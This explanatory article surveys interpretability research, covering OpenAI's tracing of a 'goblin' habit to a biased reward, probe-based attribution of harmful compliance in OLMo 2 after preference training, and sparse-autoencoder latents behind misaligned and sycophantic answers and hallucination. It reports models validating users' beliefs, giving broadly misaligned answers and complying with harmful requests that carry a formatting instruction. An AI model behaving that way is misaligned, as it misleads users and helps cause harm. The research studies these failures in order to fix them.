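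The rise was larger with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found that the goblin mentions were concentrated in responses using ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose a personality, which placed a set of instructions (a system prompt) before the conversation. The Nerdy prompt asked for a wise mentor who used language playfully. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses had, on average, about 78 times as many mentions as other responses.

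OpenAI suspected that training was amplifying the habit, so it used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same RL tasks with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score answers higher if they contained "goblin" or "gremlin". That figure measures how consistent the bias was, not how large. Even a small bias can add up over many rounds of training. If each round multiplied the odds of an answer mentioning a goblin by 1.1, 25 rounds would raise the rate from 1 answer in 1,000 to about 1 in 90.

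The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions of goblins also increased in answers without it. OpenAI tracked both kinds of answer during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if mentions had risen from 10 to 40 per thousand answers with the prompt and from 0.5 to 2 without it, they would have quadrupled in both while remaining far more common with the prompt.

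OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's outputs reinforced its habit of mentioning goblins. Answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning were included in the examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so later training taught it to repeat those mentions. A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

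OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4, although it never had a Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that bans talk of creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

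### What the goblin investigation leaves open

The evidence that the Nerdy reward increased mentions of goblins is good. The reward favoured the words, mentions rose during training, and they were most common where the reward applied. The increase in GPT-5.5 shows that the Nerdy prompt was not the whole cause. However, OpenAI did not report the most direct test, which is to train two otherwise identical models, one with the biased reward and one without. Nor did it explain why a reward for nerdiness favoured goblins over, for example, wizards.

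People outside the company can do much less. The LessWrong forum post *goblin mode 24 hours later* sampled ten replies from each of five OpenAI models and found at most one that mentioned goblins. The post treats this as evidence against the idea that reward training caused the habit, though it calls the study surface-level. The sample was too small to support that conclusion. If 2% of a model's replies mentioned goblins, ten replies would include none about 82% of the time.

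OpenAI's account does not mention internal features. It explains why the habit arose and how it spread, but not what happens inside the model when it produces "goblin" rather than another word. Training could have strengthened the effect of a goblin feature, strengthened a feature for whimsical language that raises the scores of many creature words, or made small changes throughout the network that correspond to no particular feature.

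Removing a goblin latent would help distinguish these possibilities. If the habit depended on that latent alone, the metaphors should disappear, but if it depended on a feature for whimsy, the model might switch to gremlins or raccoons. The variety of creatures in GPT-5.5's training data fits the whimsy explanation better, although the reward could have favoured each word separately.

Nobody seems to have published a feature-level study of the goblins in OpenAI's models. OpenAI has a suitable method, which it used to find the toxic persona latent. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) summarises it. Using this method to compare versions of a model from before and after the Nerdy training could show which latents changed and whether steering with them makes the model mention goblins.

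### Goblins in smaller models

The closest thing to such a study is *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which recreated the habit in two open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B, by fine-tuning them on answers that all mentioned goblins. The researchers put the same system prompt before every example, then tested whether the habit also appeared under other prompts. One of their 15 training prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

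Training under a specific prompt could limit mentions of goblins almost entirely to answers given under that prompt, but not if the model had already learned the habit with no system prompt. The table gives the share of answers that mentioned goblins, averaged over three specific prompts.

| Goblin training | Under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
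| No system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| No system prompt, then the specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training without a system prompt had already made goblins common under other prompts, so it accounts for much of the 68.0%. Adding training with the specific prompt raised the rate under other prompts by about 22 percentage points, even though that training alone had produced almost no goblins there. This fits OpenAI's feedback loop, in which goblins from one personality enter the general training data and later training spreads them further. It isn't a full reconstruction, because these models learned by imitation, while the habit in OpenAI's models began with a reward.

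Zhao and colleagues also found that the model's activations before training could help predict how far a habit would spread. For each system prompt, they averaged the activations over 10,000 web texts and measured how far this average was from the average with no system prompt. The closer a prompt was to this default, the more widely habits learned under it tended to spread. Across four habits, including goblins and flattery, the correlation between a prompt's distance from the default and how little the habit spread averaged 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama.

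The researchers replaced the trained model's activations in one layer with those of the original model. When the goblin mentions had stayed confined to a specific prompt, replacing the activations at that prompt's tokens greatly reduced them. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the mentions spread widely, and the replacement worked best at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. OpenAI's latent for the helpful assistant persona was also most active at the end of that marker. These tests narrow down where in the text and the network the habit is carried, but they don't identify a goblin feature.

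The same study tested a way to contain such habits. While the model was learning to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt, the researchers penalised it for changing the answers it gave without a system prompt. In Llama, this cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training prompt stayed above 60%. In principle, a developer could therefore give one personality the habit of talking about goblins without giving it to every other personality.

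### From a direction back to the training data

OpenAI could compare answers with and without "goblin" because it knew which word to look for. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, traced a behaviour that cannot be identified by a single word. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developer, AllenAI, published its training data and intermediate versions. After SFT, AllenAI trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour the accepted answer in each pair over the rejected one.

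Before DPO, the model refused almost all harmful requests. Afterwards, it sometimes complied if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. For example, the DPO model always refused a plain request for a message spreading false information about a competitor, but it complied in 95% of samples when the researchers added "(no more than 50 words)". Across 120 such prompts, 7.63% of its responses were harmful. This is distraction, since a word limit has no bearing on whether the model should refuse.

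To find the training pairs responsible, Xiao and Aranguri collected 150 prompts that triggered the behaviour. For each one, they ran a harmful answer and a harmless answer through the model from before DPO, and averaged the activations at layer 20 over each answer's tokens. They subtracted one average from the other:

v = ā(harmful answer) − ā(harmless answer)

The average of the 150 differences gave a single direction, the probing vector. They then calculated a similar difference for each of the 378,341 training pairs:

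v_d = ā(accepted answer) − ā(rejected answer)

A pair's score is the cosine similarity between its difference vector, v_d, and the probing vector. If the probing vector were (1, 0) and v_d were (3, 4), the score would be 3/5 = 0.6, so training on that pair should push the model towards the behaviour. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers would change v_d to (−3, −4) and the score to −0.6.

In most of the highest-scoring pairs, the user made a harmful request, often with detailed instructions about tone or format, and the accepted answer complied while the rejected one refused. In one, the user asked for a poem mocking a public figure's appearance. Twenty language models had written the answers, and GPT-4o had graded them. The grading sometimes favoured compliance, although nobody had set out to teach the model to comply.

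Adding the probing vector to the pre-DPO model raised its harmful response rate from 0% to 29% on prompts with formatting instructions, but had little effect on harmful requests without them. Xiao and Aranguri then ran a stronger test by changing the training data and repeating DPO from the start. They compared their ranking with a gradient-based method and with a language model that judged how toxic the answers were. The table shows the share of harmful responses after retraining.

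| Pairs chosen by | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing vector | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |
| Gradients | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Random choice | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |

Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the data, cut harmful responses by 63%. Swapping the labels on those pairs cut harmful responses by 78%, but swapping the labels on random pairs also cut them by 35%, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of the 78% reduction. Swapping labels lowered accuracy on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%, whereas removing pairs caused no such loss.

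The other two methods did better when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs. Small differences in the table mean little, since removing random pairs produced rates from 6.67% to 8.18%. The probing vector has a clearer advantage in price. Ranking the whole dataset with it cost about $30 in computing, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the judge.

The harmful rate fell the most, to 1.17%, when the researchers removed every pair that involved any of four source models. They chose these models with a variant of their method that compares each pair with the 150 differences separately. Each ranking method picked a different set of four, but removing the pairs from any of these sets brought the rate down to 3.28% or less, so much of the benefit may not depend on identifying exactly the right sources.

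Aranguri works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools such as Ember and therefore has a commercial interest in showing that activations are useful. The retraining results are harder to dismiss for that reason than a steering demonstration would be, and they include the cases where rival methods did better.

Xiao and Aranguri also tried to find behaviours without choosing them in advance, by grouping ordinary user prompts and training pairs by the similarity of their activation differences. The groups revealed several effects of DPO, including bold headings, longer replies to greetings and compliance with harmful requests. The paper credits this technique with finding the effect of formatting instructions, but Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a shorter account on the company's website, does not claim that the technique alone would have found that effect, which the researchers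 had first noticed in a set of real user prompts.

Counting topics in the training data would be a poor way to judge their effect on the model. *Watch the Weights* (2025) compared the topics in samples of an OLMo model's post-training data with the directions found by analyzing the fine-tuned model. Political content made up 1.74% to 3.74% of the samples but corresponded to none of the directions, while content specific to the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and corresponded to three. Mentions of goblins in the training data may likewise have little effect unless the training rewards them or teaches the model to imitate them.

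### Why a habit exists and how it works

A habit's origin is the part of training that produced it, and its mechanism is what happens inside the model each time the habit appears. Knowing one usually isn't enough to identify the other. The goblin reward could have worked through a goblin feature or a feature for whimsy. OpenAI's toxic persona latent became more active after training on bad advice in any of eight fields, so its activity alone doesn't show which field the training covered.

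Explanations from training and from features compete only when someone uses one to answer a question better suited to the other. A strong goblin feature would not explain why the model has a habit that its predecessors lacked, because the feature's strength itself needs explaining. Features are more useful for explaining particular answers, since the biased reward would not explain why one answer about debugging mentions a goblin and the next doesn't. For attraction as a general tendency, training is the more fundamental explanation, and it would hold even if no feature corresponded to the tendency.

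Each kind of explanation can also be used to test the other. Xiao and Aranguri used their direction to predict which training pairs mattered, and retraining largely confirmed the prediction. If removing those pairs had made no difference, they would have had good reason to doubt that the direction captured what DPO taught the model.

A developer who knows a habit's origin can prevent it in the next model, but doing so requires training records and often an expensive new training run. OpenAI learned the origin of the goblins too late for GPT-5.5 and had to rely on an instruction in Codex. A developer who knows the mechanism could have another way to correct a finished model, by turning down the latents responsible. The developer would then have to check that the model could still write about goblins when a user asked for a fairy tale.

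## Whether a feature that can steer an answer also caused it

Developers have to find the latents responsible for a habit before they can turn them down. Steering identifies latents that can produce the habit, but those latents may not have caused it. A latent that steers strongly may have been inactive when the model showed the habit.

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, measured how far a feature's ability to steer answers can differ from its role in producing them. They studied a latent in Gemma 2 2B that tends to be active on names the model doesn't recognise. Adding a large amount of the latent's direction raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the latent, at the name only, to a high value that it reaches on ordinary prompts, the share rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. When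 they set it far above its natural range at the same place, the share rose by 12 points.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing use attribution to look for latents that contributed to a particular answer. Their method estimates what would have happened if a latent had been at its average level.

### From ablation to attribution

Let L be the model's loss on a completion, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives it after a certain prompt. A lower loss means a more likely completion. Take one token of the prompt, at a middle layer, with activation a. Let d be a latent's direction, with length 1, and let ā be the average activation over many prompts. Setting the projection a·d to its average changes the activation to

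a′ = a − ((a − ā)·d) d

If this raises the loss, the direction was making the completion more likely. OpenAI's SAEs typically have about 2 million latents, too many to test one at a time, so attribution uses the gradient g, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each number in the activation changes. For a small edit, the change in loss is roughly the gradient multiplied by the edit:

L(a′) − L(a) ≈ g·(a′ − a) = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d) = δ

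A latent scores high only if it can strongly steer the answer, which g·d measures, and this prompt contains much more of the latent's direction than usual, which (a − ā)·d measures.

| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| g·d | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Activation above average | 3 | 0.1 |
| Attribution, δ | 1.2 | 0.2 |

By this estimate, adding one unit of latent A would make the completion about 1.5 times as likely, and adding one unit of latent B would make it 7.4 times as likely. But setting A to its average would cut the completion's probability to 30% of its original value, while setting B to its average would cut it only to 82%. A therefore contributed more to this completion, even though B has a larger effect per unit.

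Some latents make almost any fluent answer more likely. To discount them, Dupre la Tour and Mossing compare an unwanted completion with an acceptable one from the same prompt. The model reads from left to right, so the activations on the prompt's tokens are the same for both and only the gradients differ. If g·d for latent A is −0.1 on the acceptable completion, its attribution there is 0.3, and the difference is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. The researchers average these differences over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs.

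Because the model wrote both completions from the same prompt, which one it produced each time was random. The attribution difference can explain why the unwanted answer was likely, but not why the model gave it one time and the acceptable answer another. It also leaves out latents that become active only while the model is answering, such as one that is activated by the answer's first sentence and influences the rest.

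Attribution also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a latent's average activation, a latent that is equally active on every prompt gets zero attribution, even if the behaviour depends on it. This could be a serious gap when explaining why a model is generally attracted to some concept.

### Misaligned answers and undesirable validation

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested the method on two models, one of which had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts and kept the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences. Many of these latents had directions close to the model's output directions for words such as "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent" and "satan".

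The other model sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have. For this model, the researchers used 148 pairs and again kept the top 100 latents.

For comparison, they also selected the 100 latents whose activity differed most between each model and a separate, well-behaved one. This is the first step of the method Wang and colleagues used to find the toxic persona latent. This comparison needs two closely related models, whereas attribution needs only the misbehaving one.

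The researchers then steered with every latent on both lists. They subtracted each latent's direction from the misbehaving model to see whether its answers improved, and added it to the well-behaved model to see whether its answers got worse. GPT-5 graded the results. In both tests, the list chosen by attribution had more latents that changed the model's behaviour, and the average effect of its latents was larger. Attribution is therefore a better way to shortlist latents for steering, at least in these two models.

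### The "provocative" latent

The same latent had the largest attribution difference in both cases. It also had the strongest steering effect of any latent on either list, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

The feature promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable", "revolt" and "evil". The web texts that activate it most are long political arguments, and steering with it produces aggressive, incendiary writing. Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature and stated in a section heading that it causes both phenomena.

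The researchers selected this latent from 2 million, separately in two sets of answers, so the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence. It could reflect a shared cause, as the researchers propose, or a shared style, since unwanted answers of both kinds may contain more emphatic language than acceptable ones. If they do, a latent that raises the probability of emphatic words would score well in both comparisons, even if something else caused the model to give bad advice or agree with the user.

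The steering results don't distinguish between these explanations, because a model pushed towards violent rhetoric will probably give answers that count as misaligned, whatever made the original model misbehave.

### How well attribution predicts removal

Attribution assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate as the latent moves to its average. This assumption fails badly when the model is nearly certain. Suppose z is a latent's projection above its average and the completion has probability 1/(1 + e^(−2z)). At z = 3 the probability is 99.8%, and small changes in z hardly affect it, so the attribution is only 0.015. Moving the latent to its average (z = 0) would cut the probability to 50% and raise the loss by 0.69, about 47 times the estimate. Calculating gradients at several points between 3 and 0 would reveal the drop, but takes more computation.

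In *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), Zhang and Wang measured such errors for 14 combinations of model and task. They replaced parts of a model's activations with those from a contrasting prompt and compared the actual effects with the gradient estimates. For the five components with the largest effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the full range of effects. In GPT-2 Small, the estimate for one attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) was less than a quarter of its true effect, so the estimates ranked it 27th instead of 7th.

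The approximation was much more accurate for SAE latents. Across about 2,500 latents in each of two layers of GPT-2 Small, estimated and actual effects had a correlation of at least 0.9996. A single latent is usually a small part of the activation, which may explain this accuracy. Even with such a high correlation, the estimates can still be wrong for latents with small effects, and the test covered only one task in a small model. Estimated and actual effects matched less closely in Templeton and colleagues' removal tests on Claude 3 Sonnet.

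When the estimates do fail, a few components may cause most of the error. In one GPT-2 experiment reported in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of it. Researchers could therefore use attribution to screen millions of latents, then check the leading candidates by removing them one by one.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared attribution with removal in four models, including Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. When removing a latent had any effect, gradients correctly predicted 91% to 97% of the time whether the answer would become more or less likely. A line fitted to the latent's activity and the model's output predicted this correctly 17% to 35% of the time. Many of its predictions failed because it was fitted using only the last token, where some of the latents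 were never active.

In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B had to complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that ranked first by its statistical association with the answer barely changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the latent that ranked 23rd was an edit a quarter of the size, but it raised the probability from 34.9% to 40.3%, so that latent had been suppressing the right answer. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their results, but in their broader comparison, groups of latents chosen by attribution also usually had larger effects when removed on new prompts than groups chosen by the difference in average activity.

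This removal test supports OpenAI's preference for attribution over activation differences. The tasks were simple, such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers, so the result may not carry over to misalignment.

Guo and colleagues also found that attribution predicted the effects of gentle steering almost exactly. But when they moved the activation by five times a latent's highest observed value, the actual effect differed from the attribution estimate by more than half for 65% to 74% of the latents they had selected by association. Very strong steering can therefore reveal little about how a latent behaves at ordinary strengths.

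### Credit for latents that were not active

The formula projects the activation onto a latent's direction and ignores the SAE's encoder, which computes how active each latent is. Dupre la Tour and Mossing chose this for simplicity, but it weakens the claim that attribution finds latents that were active in the prompt.

The directions from the earlier toy case show why. Let d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that only latent 1 is active, with strength 2, so the activation is (2, 0). The projection onto d₂ is still 1.2 because the directions overlap. If the averages are zero and the gradient is (−0.5, 0), then

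δ₁ = 0.5 × 2 = 1.0

δ₂ = 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36

Latent 2 has a strength of zero but gets more than a third as much credit as latent 1. The scores also add up to 1.36, but removing the entire activation would raise the loss by only 1.0.

This kind of overlap is common. Among the latents Guo and colleagues selected, other latents' projections could predict about 99% of the variation in a typical latent's projection. A high attribution score may therefore reflect a family of similar directions. The "provocative" latent could be the best representative of such a family even if a different member was active. Multiplying the gradient by each latent's activation strength from the encoder would avoid attributing the answer to inactive latents, but it could miss a general concept because of absorption, where a more specific latent activates in place of the general one.

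Using the encoder doesn't always improve predictions of the model's output. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied Top-k SAEs that keep 16 or 32 latents per token. In 74% to 89% of cases, setting one latent to zero changed which latents the next layer's SAE selected. A standard attribution graph, which estimates how latents in one layer affect those in the next, assumes this selection stays fixed. In one pair of layers in Pythia-70M, the typical error in the predicted change was 74% of the actual change. Repeating the selection step cut the error to 12%.

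But when Li used the improved predictions to estimate the effect on the model's choice of verb, they did worse than the standard ones. The model's later layers take the residual stream as input, and the SAE's abrupt changes in selection exaggerated the changes in it. The selection step matters more for tracing effects from one latent to another than for estimating the effect on an answer.

### Average scores and individual answers

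Averaging attribution over 35 or 148 pairs reduces noise, but it can hide differences between prompts. If a latent scores 2 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest, its average is 1, even though it doesn't score 1 on any prompt.

In a study of film reviews, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) found that latents with high average scores were often inactive in a given sentence, so removing them there changed nothing. Among active latents, scores for the individual sentence were no better than the averages at predicting which latents mattered most, but were better at predicting the direction of the effect.

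In the same study, three attribution methods agreed with one another fairly well (correlations of 0.42 to 0.80), but their scores had a correlation of at most 0.28 with the size of the measured steering effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement between methods is not evidence that they have found the causes. However, the methods were applied to the output of a separate classifier trained on the latents, while the steering effects came from GPT-2 itself. That difference may explain some of the mismatch, so the low correlation is weak evidence against OpenAI's method.

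### Steering as the final check

Dupre la Tour and Mossing chose latents for their contribution to an answer and then tested whether those latents could steer it, which is a different property. In the worked example, latent A contributed six times as much as latent B, but steering both by the same amount would make B look more important. Their result shows that latents with high attribution also tend to be effective for steering, but it doesn't confirm how much each contributed to the original answers.

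Subtracting a latent from the misbehaving model is closer to testing what happens when the latent is removed. But as with the toxic persona latent, subtraction can push the activation well below its normal level and improve the answers through some other mechanism.

There is reason to prefer steering to removal. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas a model can adopt, found in a preliminary check that removing one latent rarely changed the behaviour associated with it. The paper attributes this to redundant latents, which can hide the effect of removing a latent but not the effect of adding one.

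Steering is also a hard test to pass. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), AI agents searched for latents that represent given concepts. Many of the latents they chose activated strongly on the right texts, but few reliably changed what the model wrote. The latents that Claude Opus 5 and three other models picked for Portuguese had no effect on any of six test prompts.

Even given both points, a successful steering test is not evidence about what caused the original answer. Removing the whole group of redundant latents would address redundancy more directly.

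The grading adds some uncertainty because GPT-5 both scored the steered answers and described the "provocative" latent's texts and effects. If GPT-5 tends to mark heated language as misaligned, the latent will seem more closely tied to misalignment than it is. Human graders could check a sample for this bias. Che and Li compared the model that labelled their answers with human labels on 574 responses, and its balanced accuracy was 94%.

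### How much of a behaviour a feature carries

Che and Li exchange a feature's natural values between two matched prompts and measure how much of the difference in behaviour moves with them. For example, a model should prefer "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Let Y(c, Z) be the strength of the preference for the singular verb on prompt c when the feature has value Z. If c₀ and Z₀ are the plural prompt and its natural value, and c₁ and Z₁ are the singular ones, then

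installation = [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)]

averaging the top and bottom over all pairs. A score of 1 means that copying in the singular value reproduces the whole difference. Removal copies the plural value into the singular prompt and measures how much of the difference disappears. In a rescue test, the researchers disrupt an earlier layer, restore the feature later on, and measure how much of the lost behaviour returns.

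| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 147 latents for verb agreement, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Latent for unfamiliar names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not tested |
| Latent for familiar names, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not tested |
| Familiarity direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Familiarity direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |

The verb latents show that features at their natural strength can account for nearly all of a behaviour, but it took 147 of them, across six places in a tiny model, to do this for one grammatical choice. Neither of the two single latents had any effect clearly different from zero, even the one that had steered so strongly.

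The familiarity directions are differences between average activations for known and unknown names. In Llama, copying the direction's natural value produced most of the difference in how often the model declined to answer, but removing the direction changed little. So a feature at ordinary strength can cause a behaviour without being necessary for it. Che and Li caution that they changed the activation at only one token and that later layers may make up for the missing information, so the small effect of removal could understate the direction's role.

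OpenAI's account of the "provocative" latent includes no comparable figure. Researchers could obtain one by rerunning the prompts that led to misaligned answers with the latent held at its average, then counting how many answers are still misaligned. Repeating this with the top 100 latents together, and with 100 others of similar strength, would show whether the misalignment depends on the group found by attribution.

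## Whether features explain mistaken recognition of familiar things

Neither of the two single latents that Che and Li tested had a clear effect at its ordinary strength. Both came from an earlier study of why models make up facts. A model asked about a basketball player it has no information about can say so or make up a birthplace. The made-up answer counts as distraction if the name merely looks familiar and that familiarity keeps the model from answering that it doesn't know. A feature that responds to familiar names is an obvious possible cause.

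### Latents for known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They collected the names of basketball players, films, cities and songs and had the models complete sentences such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded the rest.

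For each SAE latent, they recorded whether it was active on the last token of each name and calculated

separation = (share of known names on which it is active) − (share of unknown names on which it is active)

They did this separately for the four kinds of name and ranked each latent by its lowest score, so a latent scoring 0.9 on films, cities and songs but 0.1 on players would rank below one scoring 0.5 on all four. They also excluded latents that were active on more than 2% of random tokens. The highest-ranked latent became the known-name latent, and they reversed the subtraction to find the unknown-name latent. Both came from the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-name latent is active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name latent is active on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

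The latents might only have measured how predictable a word is, since "Submarine" is easy to guess after "Yellow". Ferrando and colleagues checked this on ordinary web text and found almost no relationship (correlations of at most 0.07). They also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended:

| Model | Known-name latent active | Unknown-name latent active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% |
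| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13% | 76% |

The latents mostly classify these songs correctly, but the known-name latent is active on 6% to 22% of songs that the models should not know. Some of these activations may not be errors, because a new song can share its title with an old one. The rest look like mistaken recognition. If the models invented facts mainly about those songs, the latent would explain the inventions well, but the paper doesn't report what the models said about the songs.

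### Turning recognition up and down

The researchers found the latents in the base models and then used them to steer the chat versions, which Google had trained to decline some questions. They gave Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown names of each kind. Adding the unknown-name latent's direction, at about twice the size of the whole activation, made the model decline nearly all of them. Adding it also made the model say it couldn't provide LeBron James's birthplace.

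Adding the known-name latent reduced refusals only slightly. At least once, it did make the model treat an unfamiliar name as familiar. The model had declined to say when a player called Wilson Brown was born, but with the latent added it described him as a baseball player born on 1 August 1994. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the latent didn't reduce refusals at all. So the evidence is much stronger for the opposite error, in which a model treats a familiar name as unfamiliar.

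Steering results also changed erratically as the strength increased. When the researchers asked where a player called Leo Barnhorst was born, the unsteered model answered Berlin. At a strength of 200, it replied that it had no access to such information. At 500, within the range used in the main experiment, it replied that the question was about "a professional soccer player". At 600, it again replied that it could not help.

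Ferrando and colleagues also edited the weights of Gemma 2 2B so that no part of the model could write along the unknown-name direction, and refusals fell sharply. Che and Li found little effect when they removed the same latent's natural value, but they removed it only at the name's last token. The weight edit applies at every token and layer, and it also removes anything else the model writes along that direction. These differences could explain the conflicting results.

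The latents may also affect how well a model retrieves facts. Some attention heads copy facts about a name from its last token to the position where the model writes its answer, and they attend more strongly to known names. Adding the known-name latent increased attention to the name, and adding the unknown-name latent reduced it. To test whether other latents would have the same effects, the researchers compared each with ten random ones. The known-name latent increased attention significantly more than all ten in both Gemma models, and more than seven of them in Llama. The unknown-name latent reduced attention significantly more than nine random latents in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. The second-best unknown-name latent in Gemma 2 9B reduced it significantly more than nine.

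Che and Li tested whether recognizing a name helps Gemma 2 2B retrieve facts, using things that have both a common name and a rare alias. The model was more accurate when given the common name. Copying the known-name latent's value from the common name to the alias did not produce the same gain, although it should help if recognition helps the model retrieve facts.

Che and Li also cite two other studies that suggest the explanation is more complicated. Vicentino (2026) found that steering one feature in a Qwen model did not bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy, and that removing several features made it hallucinate more. Galeone and colleagues (2026) found that the direction for detecting made-up names can differ from the direction that makes a model decline to answer.

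### When declining is the default

Anthropic's account describes another way recognition can go wrong. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the steps between prompt and answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024. They trained a "replacement model" in which 30 million features replace the neurons of the feed-forward networks. For a given prompt, they used this model to graph which features increased or reduced the activity of others. They then tested their main conclusions from the graph by changing groups of features in the original model.

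In this account, features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default, and features for known entities suppress them when the model recognises a name. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, for example, Michael Jordan's name is enough to suppress the default features. The mechanism misfires for someone like the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose name is familiar enough to suppress these features even when the model lacks the fact the user wants.

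Suppose the default adds 3 points to the score for declining, and the model declines whenever the total is above zero. An unknown name leaves the total at 3, so the model declines. A very famous name subtracts 5, leaving −2, and a moderately famous one subtracts 4, leaving −1, so the model answers in both cases. If the model has learned the moderately famous person's job but none of their publications, it still gives an answer when asked about the publications, but a made-up one.

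Ferrando and colleagues' method shows why a single recognition feature would lead to this mistake. In "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", the model processes the whole title before "directed by", so a latent active at the end of the title can reflect how much the model can correctly state about the film, but not whether it can name the director. The researchers also count a film as known if the model gets only two facts about it right, so the model may still get a known film's director wrong.

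Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases are ones where the method worked. When they inhibited features, they usually set them to a negative multiple of their original strength, which goes further than removing them. The method takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so its graphs can't show recognition changing what the model attends to, an effect Ferrando and colleagues found in their experiments.

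### When answering is the default

Other models may not decline by default. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026), which measures how well models recognise people and projects, found that some models often declined when a name was obscure, while others always wrote a confident biography.

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) looked more closely at when models decline to answer and when they invent an answer. The study's 784 questions include 153 on obscure facts that were probably in the training data, such as who won the Best Actor Oscar at the 1968 ceremony. Qwen3-1.7B got about two-thirds of these wrong and never declined to answer one. All 147 of its refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all of those questions mention a year. Whether this model declines seems to depend more on the date than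 on whether it knows the answer.

Kazei then used a probe to try to predict, from the activation just before the first word of the reply, whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer. A probe could succeed just by detecting a date, so Kazei compared it with classifiers that were given only information about the question, such as its wording, length and subject. The probe was more accurate than these classifiers by 7.4 percentage points in Qwen and 16.3 in Gemma 2 2B. In Llama 3.2 3B, the gain was 2.2 points, within the variation between test runs. The activations of at least two of these models therefore contain information about the coming refusal that these classifiers couldn't get from the question.

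In Qwen, Kazei found three directions for refusal: one from the probe, one from an SAE latent and one from a direct search for a direction that made the model decline. They were 50° to 81° apart. Where the model had invented an answer, adding any of them to its activations usually made the reply start like a refusal, most often with "As". But only about a third of these replies went on to decline, and the rest gave an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same words, without changing its activations, produced refusals at the same rate. The directions seem to control how the reply opens, and the opening sometimes leads to a refusal.

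Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into invented answers but did not change the correct ones. This fits the idea that the model stores facts separately from the mechanism that determines whether it answers.

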